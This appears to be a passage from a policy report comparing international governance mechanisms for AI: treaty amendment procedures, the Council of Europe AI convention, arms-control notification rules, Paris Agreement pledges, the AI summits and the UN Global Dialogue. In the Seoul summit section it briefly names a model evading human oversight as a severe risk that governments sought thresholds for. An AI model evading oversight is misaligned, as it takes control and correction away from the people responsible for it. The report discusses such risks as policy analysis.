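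The members have agreed on their adjustments by consensus, without a vote. The voting rule probably still helps, because a government that knows the others could outvote it has reason to ask for concessions instead of blocking the proposal. In 1990 the members turned the 50 per cent cut in CFCs into a phase-out by 2000, and in 1992 industrial countries brought their deadline forward to 1996.

Members must amend the Protocol to control a new chemical. Amendments have expanded the list from eight ozone-depleting substances to 96. In 2016 the Kigali Amendment added 18 hydrofluorocarbons, which do little harm to the ozone layer but warm the climate. It entered into force in 2019 with far more than the required 20 ratifications, but China joined only in 2021 and the United States in 2022. The fast procedure makes existing duties stricter, while each state decides whether to accept new ones.

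The Protocol gave poorer countries ten extra years to meet the first limits. From 1990 they also had help from a Multilateral Fund, which pays the additional cost of switching to other chemicals. The fund has received more than $4 billion, and developing and industrial countries each hold seven seats on its executive committee. China joined the Protocol in 1991 and India in 1992, after both had stayed out in 1987. The Protocol also has a non-compliance procedure, which a government can start against itself. A committee of ten members examines the case, and a meeting of all members may then offer assistance, issue a caution or suspend some of the country's rights under the Protocol.

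The adjustment procedure would suit an AI rule that sets a number, such as the amount of computation above which a developer must test a model. Under the Montreal procedure, a proposal needs about 14 to 16 months to take effect, including the six months' notice before the meeting. That is faster than a protocol, but too slow for the revisions every couple of months that Heim and Koessler have in mind.

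Setting the required majority would be difficult. The original 1987 Montreal rule required a two-thirds majority that represented at least half of the members' consumption of the controlled chemicals. A similar rule based on computing power would give the United States something close to a veto, but without one it would be unlikely to join. The ozone negotiators also had an easier task because they could count the chemicals in tonnes, there were only a few large producers, and some companies expected to profit from substitutes.

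### What the Council of Europe convention requires

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the European Union, opened an AI convention for signature in Vilnius (Council of Europe, 2024). The convention's preamble describes it as a framework that further instruments may supplement.

Each party must take measures so that AI systems respect human rights, privacy and equality, and so that nobody uses them to undermine elections, courts or other democratic institutions. People whose rights are significantly affected by an AI system must have enough information to contest its decisions and a way to complain to the authorities. Each party must also set up or name an independent body with the powers and resources to oversee compliance at home.

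Article 16 comes closest to the commitments made at Bletchley and Seoul. It obliges parties to have measures for identifying, assessing, preventing and reducing the risks of AI to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The measures must apply repeatedly over a system's life and include monitoring and documentation. They must also require tests, "where appropriate", before a system's first use and after significant changes. A government must consider whether to ban or suspend uses it finds incompatible with human rights. A model that could help someone build a biological weapon threatens the right to life, so a government could read Article 16 as covering such models, but the text doesn't oblige it to. Villalobos and Maas think the convention pays too little attention to the risks of the most advanced models.

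Most duties require a party to "adopt or maintain" measures. In its explanatory report, the Council of Europe (2024) confirms that existing laws may be enough, that even guidance without legal force can count as a measure, and that the drafters did not intend to create new human rights obligations. A country with good laws may therefore ratify the convention without changing any of them.

### Companies, research and defence

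The convention applies in full to public authorities and to companies that act on their behalf. For other companies' activities, including most of what frontier developers do, each party may either apply the convention's duties or take "other appropriate measures" to deal with the risks. It must declare its choice when it signs or ratifies, and it can change the declaration at any time.

Hoxtell traces this choice to the American position. Congress was still debating whether to regulate AI, so the Biden administration's negotiators wanted a treaty on the public sector alone. Stoyanova's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* also attributes the treatment of public and private actors to the setting of the treaty negotiations. A report to the Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly (PACE) called the unequal treatment regrettable and recommended that member states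 apply the full duties to companies when ratifying the treaty.

In the declarations made so far, the European Union and Norway have undertaken to apply the full duties to companies, while Ukraine has chosen other measures. The EU will rely on its own AI Act. According to Hoxtell, EU officials knew during the negotiations that compliance with the Act would satisfy the convention, so the treaty requires little of the EU, its first party, beyond what EU law already does.

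Three exclusions limit the convention further. It doesn't cover national defence. Parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security, on the understanding that these activities respect international law. It also leaves out research and development on systems "not yet made available for use", unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

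The research exclusion matters most for frontier AI, because it could cover the months of internal use before a release. The convention doesn't define "made available for use", so the exclusion might or might not cover a model that a company's engineers use every day but no customer can buy. Parties must still exchange information, as appropriate, about significant risks that have arisen in research.

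### What the Conference could do alone

Once the convention is in force, its Conference of the Parties can recommend how to interpret and apply it, hold public hearings, help settle disputes and consider additions to the text. The Conference has no fixed timetable. The Secretary General must convene it when necessary, or when requested by a majority of the parties or by the Committee of Ministers, which represents the 46 member governments. It has no scientific panel like those of the ozone treaties, but it may propose ways to bring in experts.

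Each party must report to the Conference within two years of joining and periodically after that. The Conference decides the format and process, so it could ask detailed questions about how a government makes developers test their models. It could not use the reports to examine military AI, which the convention does not cover.

If two parties disagree about the AI convention, they must seek a settlement by negotiation or any other peaceful means they choose. No court has jurisdiction over such a dispute. The European Court of Human Rights can hear a person's complaint that a state's use of AI violated the older European Convention on Human Rights, but it can't rule on whether the state complied with the AI convention.

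| Possible extension | Tool | Who must agree |
|---|---|---|
| Advise parties to assess the risks of cyber attacks or loss of control | Recommendation | The Conference |
| Ask for fuller reports on testing | Reporting format | The Conference |
| Apply the full duties to a country's companies | Declaration | That party alone |
| Admit a state that did not take part in the negotiations | Invitation | All parties and the Committee of Ministers |
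| End the exclusion of research or defence for everyone | Amendment | The Committee of Ministers and all parties |
| Add computing thresholds, inspections or a duty to pause | New treaty, such as a protocol | Each state that ratifies it |

The Conference could achieve a good deal by interpreting the treaty. The Council of Europe's 2001 convention on cybercrime predates most modern ransomware, but its members' committee has issued guidance notes explaining how its offences cover newer kinds of attack. The Conference might advise that a model in wide internal use counts as available for use. PACE's report predicted that this kind of "dynamic interpretation", together with reporting and peer pressure, would bring progress. But a recommendation creates no new legal duty, and a government that disagreed could ignore it.

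Amendments will be much harder. The Committee of Ministers must approve the text, and the amendment enters into force only after every party has accepted it. The EU and the United States have no vote in the Committee, but either could block an amendment after joining the treaty. If each party independently had a 95 per cent chance of accepting a given change, the probability that all would accept it would be 77 per cent with five parties and 34 per cent with all the present signatories. If acceptance by two-thirds of the parties were enough, the probability of reaching that threshold would be at least 97 per cent in both cases. These figures are only illustrations, because real governments influence each other, but each new party makes the treaty harder to strengthen.

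Governments that wanted stricter rules would therefore do better to negotiate a protocol among themselves. The AI convention has no special procedure for adding protocols, but the cybercrime convention gained them in 2003 and 2022. The AI convention also expressly allows parties to set higher standards on their own.

### Twenty-one signatures and one ratification

None of these mechanisms is operating yet. By late October 2026 the convention had 21 signatories and one ratification, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's official record, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. The Council of Europe (2026) announced that the European Union ratified on 15 May 2026, and in September, in *Framework Convention Marks Two Years* (2026), it described the EU as the first party. Some websites wrongly give November 2025 as the date of entry into force, but nobody had ratified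 the convention by then.

The convention needs five ratifications, at least three of them from member states of the Council of Europe. The EU isn't a member state, so it doesn't count towards the three. Fifteen of the signatories are member states, among them the United Kingdom, Norway, Switzerland and Ukraine. The other five are Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay. The convention enters into force on the first day of the month after a three-month wait from the fifth ratification. Even if four more signatories had ratified in late November 2026, it could not have entered into force before 1 March 2027.

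The delay has procedural as well as political causes. Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), which reports an analysis by the international lawyer Mujib Jimoh, mentions parliamentary votes, consultations between ministries and the preparation of new laws. The EU took 20 months from signature to ratification even though it already had its AI Act. Governments may also hesitate because ratification would start the work of the Conference, which would monitor them and gradually develop common expectations.

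Jimoh calls the convention "expressive hard law", meaning that it has the form of a binding treaty but so far serves mainly as a signal. A government gains some credit by signing and needn't change its laws. Signing does create a legal duty, though a much weaker one than those in the convention itself. Under the general law of treaties, a signatory must not defeat the treaty's object and purpose while it considers ratification.

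### Proposals for a global framework convention

Even once in force, the convention would be hard for much of the world to join. Eleven states from outside the Council of Europe took part in the negotiations and may sign. Others, including China and India, would need an invitation, and every existing party would have to consent to it. Some researchers therefore propose a separate treaty open to all states.

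Duncan Cass-Beggs and colleagues published one such proposal in 2024 at the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank. As Villalobos and Maas describe it, their Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges would have members share the benefits of AI, reduce severe global risks and make legitimate decisions about the technology's future. A protocol on risks to public safety and security would set more specific duties.

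Villalobos and Maas fear that without a common framework, the United States and its allies might conclude a treaty on model safety while China led a rival one that emphasised sharing benefits. A general treaty could cover both subjects and leave the details to protocols. They also think flexibility suits a technology whose abilities and risks remain uncertain. A detailed treaty written in a hurry could lock in the wrong rules for decades, because treaties are hard to amend.

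Slow ratification is a serious concern with this approach. The Kyoto Protocol entered into force 11 years after the UN climate convention did, and the Paris Agreement 22 years after. The first two protocols to the Convention on Biological Diversity entered into force 10 and 21 years after that convention. But these figures include the years before governments chose to negotiate. The Paris Agreement entered into force less than a year after its adoption, whereas the Kyoto Protocol took more than seven years. Ratification can be quick when the largest states want it, so the form of the treaty explains only part of the delay.

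The other main objection is that states may never add specific duties to the framework. Villalobos and Maas cite the lawyer Nele Matz-Lück, who regards the choice of a framework convention as a sign that governments are already deadlocked, in which case they will probably deadlock over the protocols too. States may treat the convention's vague duties as all that anyone can expect of them, or join the convention and refuse every protocol. Meanwhile, the public may believe that the treaty has dealt with the danger.

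One reply is that a weak treaty is better than none, since its Conference can fill gaps over time and ambitious governments can still do more. This is convincing only if the weak treaty doesn't replace a stronger one, and Villalobos and Maas acknowledge that it might. Their better answer is a hybrid treaty, with detailed duties where states already agree and general ones elsewhere. From the start, it would ban certain dangerous systems and let an international body verify compliance. If governments rejected full verification, the treaty would at least create a basic verification system that the Conference could develop without a protocol. It would also list the protocols members must negotiate, perhaps with deadlines, and make access to markets or to some benefits of AI depend on compliance.

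States may not yet agree on much. Villalobos and Maas point to UN resolutions in favour of "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI, but one of the bans they suggest would cover highly advanced systems capable of longer-range planning. A government can vote for such a resolution and still reject the ban, especially if its companies make money from AI agents that plan and carry out long tasks.

Deadlines for protocols wouldn't solve this, because states can fulfill a duty to negotiate without reaching an agreement. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has required its members to pursue negotiations on nuclear disarmament since 1970, but the nuclear powers still have their weapons. Villalobos and Maas's own example of a hybrid treaty, the Basel Convention on hazardous waste, regulated shipments in detail and left liability for damage to a later protocol. Governments adopted that protocol in 1999, but it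 hasn't entered into force because too few have ratified it. The detailed rules in the original treaty may therefore be the only ones states ever accept. Using trade and market access as leverage is more promising, since it helped bring countries into the Montreal Protocol, but it works only if the states with the largest markets are willing to do it.

Others doubt that any global treaty is within reach. *What the Council of Europe’s new treaty tells us*, a 2024 commentary in The Loop, infers from the convention's exemptions for national security and companies that UN talks may not produce a binding treaty. It draws a comparison with the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons, which no nuclear-armed state has joined.

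The European Parliament has nevertheless called for an agreement modelled on nuclear non-proliferation, as The Brussels Times reported in *MEPs push for stricter AI oversight in European democracy and governance*. The Non-Proliferation Treaty included its central ban and a duty to accept inspections from the start. Its drafters could do this because Washington and Moscow both wanted to stop other countries from getting nuclear weapons. For a similar AI treaty, the United States and China would have to agree on which systems nobody should build, and they have announced no such agreement.

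## Review meetings that renew and extend commitments

Governments can often agree to meet again even when they can't agree on a treaty. A fixed date for the next meeting puts pressure on them, because ministers dislike arriving with nothing to announce. If each member must submit a report by that date, the others can see who hasn't. Any member can also propose a new subject for the agenda, which is much easier than getting the others to negotiate a protocol on it.

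A series of review meetings can take in more topics every year without requiring anything more of anyone. A government can agree to discuss AI's effect on jobs without changing anything it does, and a host has good reason to add such subjects because they attract countries and organisations that would otherwise stay away. A stricter duty, however, has to be accepted by the governments it would burden. To see whether a commitment has become stricter, one has to follow a single duty from meeting to meeting and compare who must do what, by when, and who may check compliance.

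### Notice of military exercises

During the Cold War, an army could prepare an invasion under cover of an exercise. The United States, Canada and 33 European states addressed this danger in a small part of *The Helsinki Final Act* (1975), the concluding document of the Conference on Security and Co-operation in Europe (CSCE). The Act is not legally binding and also covers borders, trade and human rights. Each state agreed to announce any exercise of more than 25,000 troops at least 21 days ahead, or as early as possible if it arranged the exercise at shorter notice. According to the OSCE, which grew out of the conference, the rule took account of the fears of all 35 states, whereas the parallel talks on troop cuts involved only the two military alliances.

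The rule became much stricter over the next 17 years.

| | Helsinki, 1975 | Stockholm, 1986 | Vienna, 1992 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exercises to announce | More than 25,000 troops | At least 13,000 troops or 300 tanks | At least 9,000 troops or 250 tanks |
| Notice | 21 days | 42 days | 42 days |
| Soviet or Russian territory covered | A strip 250 km deep along the European borders | Everything west of the Urals | Everything west of the Urals |
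| Foreign observers | At the host's discretion | Compulsory from 17,000 troops | Compulsory from 13,000 troops or 300 tanks |
| Inspections | None | Up to three a year in each country, with no right of refusal | The same, plus visits to bases |

The first review meeting opened in Belgrade in October 1977 and added no military duties. The governments agreed only to hold a few specialist meetings and a second review in Madrid, which ran from November 1980 to September 1983, according to a chronology from the National Defense University in Washington. During the Madrid meeting, the Soviet Union held an exercise called Zapad-81 with about 100,000 troops, but did not include the number in its announcement. The United States called this a breach and could raise it at the meeting. The governments at Madrid eventually agreed that a new conference in Stockholm would negotiate measures that were militarily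 significant, verifiable and applicable as far as the Urals.

The result was the CSCE's *Document of the Stockholm Conference on Confidence- and Security-Building Measures* (1986). A state that suspected an unannounced exercise could demand an inspection, and the other state had to let the inspectors in within 36 hours. The Los Angeles Times' *Europe Security Pact Approved* reported that each of a country's three inspections a year had to come from a different state, and that delegates spent many hours on procedures for flying inspectors where they wanted to go. Exercises of more than 40,000 troops required a year's notice, and those of more than 75,000 required two years'. A government that missed these deadlines couldn't hold the exercise.

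*Accord at Stockholm*, an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, describes the Stockholm document as the first arms control agreement since SALT II, the American-Soviet treaty of 1979 on long-range nuclear weapons. Because this document, too, was not legally binding, no parliament had to ratify it, and it took effect on 1 January 1987, just over three months after its adoption. The air pollution protocols of the 1990s needed at least four years to take effect.

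### Why the exercise rules grew and then failed

The timing suggests that a change in Soviet policy mattered more than the meetings. For almost two years the Stockholm delegates made little progress. They set up working groups only at the end of 1985, and the meeting between Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev in Geneva that November gave the talks some political support. In late summer 1986 the Soviet Union indicated that it would accept inspections on its own territory, and within weeks the governments had a complete text. They stopped the conference clock on 19 September, their deadline, and finished three days later.

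Still, they could move that fast only because a conference was already under way, with a mandate and a deadline. Without it, the Soviet change of mind would probably have led to more preliminary talks about how to negotiate. The Helsinki process had survived the years of poor East-West relations because each side wanted something from it. Western governments wanted to keep human rights under review, and the Soviet Union wanted a conference on disarmament in Europe. It also helped that troops and tanks are easy to count.

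After the Cold War, governments revised the rules in a series of Vienna Documents. The 1994 edition, reprinted in the IFSH's *OSCE-Yearbook 1995/1996* (1997), extends to reserve units. A state must give the others additional information if it plans to activate a unit normally kept at 15 per cent or less of its full strength, with more than 2,000 troops for more than 21 days.

The last full revision of the Vienna Document dates from 2011. The threshold for giving advance notice of an exercise has been 9,000 troops since 1992, although armies have shrunk and fewer exercises reach it. Any change needs consensus, and Russia blocked the changes other states proposed after it annexed Crimea. Exercises that commanders call without warning their own troops are exempt from advance notice, and Russia used this exemption heavily. For the Zapad exercise of 2017, Russia and Belarus declared 12,700 troops,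 just below the 13,000 at which they would have had to invite observers. Western governments believed the real number was several times higher.

In February 2022, Ukraine used a procedure in the Vienna Document to demand an explanation for the Russian forces near its border. Russia didn't answer within the 48 hours allowed, stayed away from the meeting that followed, and invaded on 24 February. The procedure made Russia's failure to answer public, but such exposure deters a government only if it cares about being exposed.

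### Five-year pledges under the Paris Agreement

The Paris Agreement of 2015 makes review compulsory but lets each country choose what it promises. Every five years, a country must submit a new pledge on its greenhouse gas emissions, and each pledge should go beyond the last. The country must pursue policies to meet its pledge but has no legal duty to succeed. In *An Experimental Investigation into ‘Pledge and Review’ in Climate Negotiations*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2016) describe two kinds of review. Technical experts examine each country's progress towards its own pledge, and the parties periodically assess their collective progress towards limiting global warming to well below 2 °C.

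A 12-member committee oversees compliance, and the treaty requires it to be "non-adversarial and non-punitive". It takes up a case on its own initiative if a country hasn't submitted a pledge or a compulsory report. It can offer advice, recommend a plan and state publicly that a report is missing, but it can't impose a penalty or rule on whether a pledge is ambitious enough.

The deadline for the latest round of Paris Agreement pledges was 10 February 2025, and only 13 of the 195 parties met it. Many others submitted theirs later that year, before or during the annual climate conference, so the conference may have been a stronger incentive than the official deadline. The United States, which had submitted a pledge under President Biden, left the agreement in January 2026.

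Pledges have become more ambitious over the decade. When governments adopted the agreement, the world was on course for warming of 3 to 3.5 °C by the end of the century. In 2025 the UN Environment Programme estimated that fully delivering current pledges would limit warming to between 2.3 and 2.5 °C, but that existing policies would lead to 2.8 °C. Some of the improvement would have happened without the treaty, because solar panels and batteries have become far cheaper. Nobody can observe what emissions would have been without it, so Barrett and Dannenberg ran an experiment.

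### An experiment on promises and contributions

In the experiment, 195 students at a German university played in groups of five. Each player received 5 cheap chips worth €0.10 each and 15 expensive ones worth €1 each, and could keep them or put them into a common pool. Every chip in the pool, of either kind, earned each of the five players €0.05. If a group contributed 50 or fewer of its 100 chips, each player lost €20. Above 50, each additional chip reduced the chance of that loss by two percentage points, so it reached zero at 100.

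Above 50 chips, contributing an expensive chip cost a player €1 and returned only €0.45 to that player (€0.05 directly and €0.40 from the lower chance of losing €20), while the whole group gained €2.25. Each player therefore did best by keeping the chip, even though the group did best if everyone contributed. Each player would end up with €24 if everyone contributed everything and €14.50 if nobody contributed anything, including a fixed €19 that could not go into the pool.

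Each player first proposed a target for the group, and the median proposal became the target. Each then pledged an amount and contributed in two stages, and everyone could see what the others had done at each step. Neither the target nor the pledges were binding. In three of the four versions of the game, the players also graded one another from 1 (very good) to 6 (insufficient), either after the pledges, between the two stages, or at the end. The grades didn't affect anyone's earnings.

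Grading clearly raised the targets when it came after the pledges or at the end. Pledges also rose in all three versions, though the statistical evidence was weaker. Contributions didn't clearly rise in any version. Their largest increase, 19 per cent, occurred when players knew that grades would follow at the end, but a difference at least that large would arise by chance about 11 times in 100 if grading had no effect.

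Barrett and Dannenberg call the effect relatively small, but in that version the average risk of the €20 loss fell from 84 to 62 per cent, which would be a valuable reduction if real. With only nine or ten groups per version, the experiment could easily have missed a real effect of this size. It does show that pledges were a poor guide to what players gave. With one exception, players who pledged little gave little, but those who pledged a lot sometimes gave a lot and sometimes very little. When players graded one another halfway through, they based their grades on actual contributions and ignored the pledges.

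The game also left out repeated encounters, which help governments cooperate. After three practice rounds with changing partners, the students played for real only once, so nobody who broke a pledge had to face the same people again. Governments do meet again, so review may influence them more than it influenced the students. But governments can't see what happens inside a rival's AI laboratory, whereas the students could see exactly what everyone had contributed.

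### Harstad's model of pledge-and-review bargaining

The economist Bård Harstad has studied how large the pledges are likely to be. In his model, each party proposes only its own contribution, and the pledges take effect if all parties approve the whole set. If any party rejects it, they all start again after a delay.

If every party knows how much a delay would hurt the others, one party can pledge slightly less than expected and the others will still approve, because a delay would hurt them more than the small reduction. This repeats until each party pledges only what it would have done alone. But if parties are unsure how patient the others are, every reduction adds to the risk that someone will reject the whole set of pledges. Each party therefore pledges more than it would have done alone, and it pledges more as the uncertainty grows.

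In Barrett's ten-country example, a country acting alone cuts its pollution by 40 units, while full cooperation calls for 400. If the risk of rejection made each country give every other country's benefit a tenth of the weight it gives its own, it would pledge 76 units, nearly twice what it would cut alone but less than a fifth of what full cooperation calls for. Harstad also argues that modest pledges attract more members, which would help explain why nearly every country joined the Paris Agreement.

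Experimenters tested a simplified version of the procedure in a laboratory, and it seemed useful even without the uncertainty. Players who were willing to cooperate if others did could find out without risk whether their partners were willing too.

The model assumes that parties carry out the pledges they have approved, so it can't explain broken promises. Neither the Paris Agreement nor the AI summits let a country veto another's pledge, but a small group of leading AI states could adopt such a veto. Each state would write its own safety duties, and no duties would apply until every member considered the others' good enough.

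### The AI summits from Bletchley to New Delhi

The Bletchley summit of November 2023 dealt almost entirely with the dangers of frontier AI. Participants agreed on the Declaration, and a smaller group of leaders agreed on a statement about safety testing. Participants also commissioned an international scientific report on the safety of advanced AI. An interim version was ready for the next summit, and full editions followed in January 2025 and February 2026.

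At Seoul in May 2024, governments added innovation and inclusivity to the agenda but also made more specific promises about safety. Ministers from 27 countries and the EU agreed to work on shared thresholds for severe risks, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon or evading human oversight. They aimed to have proposals for discussion before the next summit, in Paris. China attended but didn't sign this statement. AI companies separately promised to publish safety frameworks by the Paris summit.

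The Paris summit of February 2025 therefore tested whether governments would follow up. The final statement praised the Bletchley and Seoul summits for advancing cooperation on safety and noted the voluntary commitments made there. It set no thresholds for severe risks and no new date for agreeing on them. Most of it concerned access to AI, jobs, the environment and AI in the public interest. Britain refused to sign partly because it thought the statement didn't deal adequately with national security. The American vice-president, JD Vance, told the summit that he had come to talk about AI's opportunities, not its safety.

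| Summit | Subjects governments added | Safety promise by governments | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, Nov 2023 | Frontier AI risks | Build a shared scientific understanding | Full reports in 2025 and 2026 |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Innovation, inclusivity | Work on shared risk thresholds before Paris | None in the Paris statement |
| Paris, Feb 2025 | Jobs, culture, energy use, public-interest AI | No new duty with a deadline | – |
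| New Delhi, Feb 2026 | Economic development, wider access to AI resources | No new duty with a deadline | – |

Some of the change was due to the hosts. France had planned a broad summit, with separate tracks on subjects such as the future of work, well before Vance's speech. But a host with Britain's priorities would also have struggled to get a stronger text on safety past the new American administration. We can't tell from the events in Paris whether the host or the administration mattered more, since both pushed in the same direction.

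More than 80 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed the New Delhi declaration a year later. It favoured secure and trustworthy AI but relied on voluntary initiatives and set no concrete duties. The United States had rejoined, and there were many more parties than in 2023, but the summits had not made testing any stricter. Later in 2026, governments that wanted more action on frontier risks also worked outside the summits, for example through the leaders' call of September and the Paris Call of November.

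The next summit will be in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027. Its two priorities are AI as a driver of prosperity and the trustworthy, responsible and safe use of AI, according to NDTV's *Geneva To Host Global AI Summit In June 2027, Switzerland Unveils Agenda*. The Swiss government also wants to establish stable processes for international dialogue. Swissinfo's *Switzerland sets out stall for 2027 AI Summit* puts the cost at about 6 million Swiss francs and reports that Fabiola Gianotti, a former head of the physics laboratory CERN, will lead the preparations. The United Arab Emirates will host in 2028, according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland to host 2027 world summit on artificial intelligence*.

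The interval between summits has grown each time, from about six months before Seoul to nine before Paris, twelve before New Delhi and sixteen before Geneva. Longer intervals give a government that misses a deadline more time before it has to explain itself to other governments.

### Three designs for future summits

*The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2025) sets out three possible designs. They wrote most of the paper before the Paris summit, so its main warnings are predictions that readers can check against later events. One of them, Henry de Zoete, led Britain's work on the Bletchley summit, which may partly explain why they viewed the first two meetings favourably.

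The narrowest design would cover only the governance of advanced AI, meaning systems at least as capable as the best available today. Velasco and colleagues expect this design to bring faster progress on serious risks, but they fear that many countries would find it too negative. A broader design would add the benefits of advanced AI, for example in scientific research, as the Seoul summit began to do. The broadest design, which was the French approach, would also cover subjects that don't depend on advanced AI, such as misinformation in general. Velasco and colleagues warn that this could draw the summits into wider disputes like those over social media.

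One proposal would divide the talks into two tracks. A core group of about 16 members, including the United States, China and the EU, would negotiate on advanced AI together with the leading companies. A larger group would discuss how AI could serve the public interest. Any political declaration would concentrate on the first track. Officials and experts would meet between annual summits to check progress on earlier promises. The hosts of three successive summits would plan the agenda together, and a small permanent staff would keep the records.

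Velasco and colleagues would give the core group control of the agenda on advanced AI but leave the host with final authority over what its summit produces. The Paris summit exposed the weakness of this arrangement. A host that cared little about frontier risks could still let the Seoul thresholds lapse, although it would have to do so in front of officials who had just reviewed them. A standing rule would be safer. The group could open every summit with a list of unfinished promises and require the members responsible for each one to set a new date or publicly withdraw it.

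The plans for Geneva follow only some of the recommendations. Switzerland and the Emirates know well in advance when they will host, so they can prepare together. But Geneva's priorities cover AI in general, and nobody has announced a separate track for advanced systems. Switzerland also isn't on the paper's provisional list of core members, and only core members could host under the proposed rules. However, Velasco and colleagues favour neutral venues that the major AI powers would be willing to attend, and Geneva is an obvious one.

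### The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance

The United Nations has a separate series of meetings open to all its members. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), a resolution adopted by consensus, provides for a yearly meeting of up to two days, alternating between Geneva and New York. Governments, companies and civil society may discuss subjects including safety, human rights and help for poorer countries. The resolution excludes military AI. A UN scientific panel presents its annual report to the meeting, and two co-chairs, one from a developing country and one from a developed country, write a summary.

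Delegations from 163 countries attended the first session in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* counts more than 60 ministers among over 3,000 participants. The session created no new duties and mainly produced the co-chairs' summary. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists the summary's four points of "emerging convergence": AI offers great benefits if countries weigh them against the risks; wide gaps in computing power and skills persist; governments must protect human rights and especially children; and no government or company can govern AI alone.

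None of these points is a common standard for testing frontier models. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, had called for something close to that: common baselines for frontier systems and common methods of verifying them, as one of the chairs recalls in a UN transcript of the session on safety. The summary covers what governments from very different countries could accept, and many of them care more about getting access to AI than about restraining it. Russia's deputy minister complained that the main suppliers of models and chips restrict access, and he offered other countries Russian technology.

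The session produced more concrete results on practical help. UN agencies presented an expanded online directory of their AI work and reported 623 initiatives for building AI skills and institutions, of which only 87 involved more than one agency. The next session can compare its figures with these, but this session produced no similar baseline for safety.

Aneja and Gupta (2026), in *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, welcome the large role of Asian, African and civil-society contributors in the preparations but doubt that more discussion will help. They argue that many of the harms on the agenda are already well documented and that the Dialogue has no authority to turn discussion into enforceable commitments. They regard the absence of the United States as a serious gap, given its influence over the AI industry. They want the Dialogue to separate questions that still need debate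 from harms that are already clear, and to seek mandatory disclosure and enforceable limits for those harms. They also object that warfare was largely missing, though the co-chairs could not have put it on the agenda because the resolution excludes it.

The co-chairs seem to share part of this criticism. The United Nations' *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*, a machine transcript of the last afternoon, records one of them saying that the gap is in practical mechanisms, not principles. He urged governments to come to the next session with "named, supported, and result-oriented commitments". They don't have to, but if a few do, participants at the session after that can ask whether those governments kept their commitments.

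The second session will take place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, seven weeks before the Geneva summit. Its co-chairs, from Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea, have a stronger mandate than their predecessors. They must consult governments to agree on "common understandings" about priorities for international AI governance. These will inform a review of the Global Digital Compact, the 2024 UN agreement that called for the Dialogue, at the General Assembly session that begins in September 2027. The Assembly may also decide then whether the Dialogue continues in its present form. Governments that want common baselines for frontier systems could propose them in the consultations, but any government can keep them out of an agreed text by objecting.

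## Monitoring, self-reporting and peer review

To review a commitment, governments have to find out what the parties have done. Someone must report the facts, someone else may check them, someone has to read the result, and a bad result should have consequences. A failure at any step can make the others pointless. In 1956 the UN's Economic and Social Council asked all UN members to report every three years on how they applied the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Half replied in the first round and more than 80 per cent in the second, according to *The Proof is in the Process* (Creamer and Simmons, 2020), a study of self-reporting under human rights treaties. But the Human Rights Commission gave the reports only a perfunctory review, and the sub-commission that received them from 1965 generally didn't read them.

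### Four ways to check a promise

Suppose a company has promised to test whether its new models can help with cyber attacks. The simplest check is to ask the company what it did. In a peer review, experts from other companies or countries read its answer and ask follow-up questions. A government institute can also run its own tests on the model. Inspectors go further: they examine the company's records and data centres and interview its staff.

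| Method | Cost | Intrusion | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-report | Low for readers, sometimes high for the party that compiles it | Slight, since the party chooses what to reveal | Whatever the party hides or hasn't noticed |
| Peer review | Experts' time and travel | Moderate, since the party must answer questions | Facts missing from the report, and mistakes the reviewers also make at home |
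| Independent testing | Specialists, computing power | High, since outsiders need access to the model | Abilities the tests don't bring out, and models nobody submits |
| Inspection | Usually the highest | Highest, since outsiders enter sites and see records | Undeclared sites, and activity between visits |

Creamer and Simmons cite a count of 227 arms control agreements, 85 of which have nothing more intrusive than self-reporting. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, members declare their stocks, inspectors from an international organisation verify the declarations on site, and any member can request a "challenge inspection" of another's facilities if it suspects that a declaration is incomplete.

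Much of the information about breaches of trade agreements comes from complaints. An exporter that loses business to an illegal tariff has good reason to tell its government, so nobody needs to go looking for breaches. Relying on complaints works badly for AI testing because the public seldom learns of a skipped test.

### What happens to a human rights report

Each of the nine main UN human rights treaties has a committee of experts. A government sends the committee a report on its laws and practices, and campaigners and national human rights institutions can send their own accounts, known as shadow reports. The committee then questions a government delegation and publishes recommendations, which most lawyers agree aren't binding.

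Creamer and Simmons read every report that states submitted under four of the treaties, which cover civil and political rights, discrimination against women, torture, and the rights of the child. The reports date from 1977 to 2014, or to 2011 for the torture convention. They scored each report between 0 and 1 for candour, meaning whether the government admitted shortcomings and described specific steps to correct them. They gave separate scores for whether a report contained relevant statistics and, for later reports, how well it answered the committee's previous criticisms.

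All three scores generally rose, although candour did not keep improving under every treaty. In 1990, fewer than 10 per cent of reports on civil and political rights contained statistics, and the share climbed from about 1995 to 2005. The scores don't show whether the statistics were accurate. According to an erratum to Creamer and Simmons, production errors made the graphs of these scores wrong when first published, and the journal has corrected them online.

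A more candid report doesn't prove that the police torture fewer people. Creamer and Simmons's evidence for an effect on conduct comes from two of their earlier studies, one on women's rights and one on torture (*Do Self-Reporting Regimes Matter?*). The studies found that states that had taken part in more rounds of reporting and review had better records, an effect Creamer and Simmons describe as modest but clearly detectable.

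Creamer and Simmons suggest several explanations for the improvements. Officials may come to accept the committee's standards or learn what has worked elsewhere, courts may use the committee's findings, and campaigners may use them to press for reform. There is some direct evidence for the last of these. In Latin America, newspaper coverage of the women's rights and torture treaties peaked in the year of a country's review, and the articles often criticized the government. When Ecuador reported on torture in 2009, a local foundation for victims of violence sent the committee evidence of ill-treatment in detention that contradicted the official account, and the committee repeated the discrepancies in its conclusions. Creamer and Simmons acknowledge that they don't test whether any of these processes caused the improvements.

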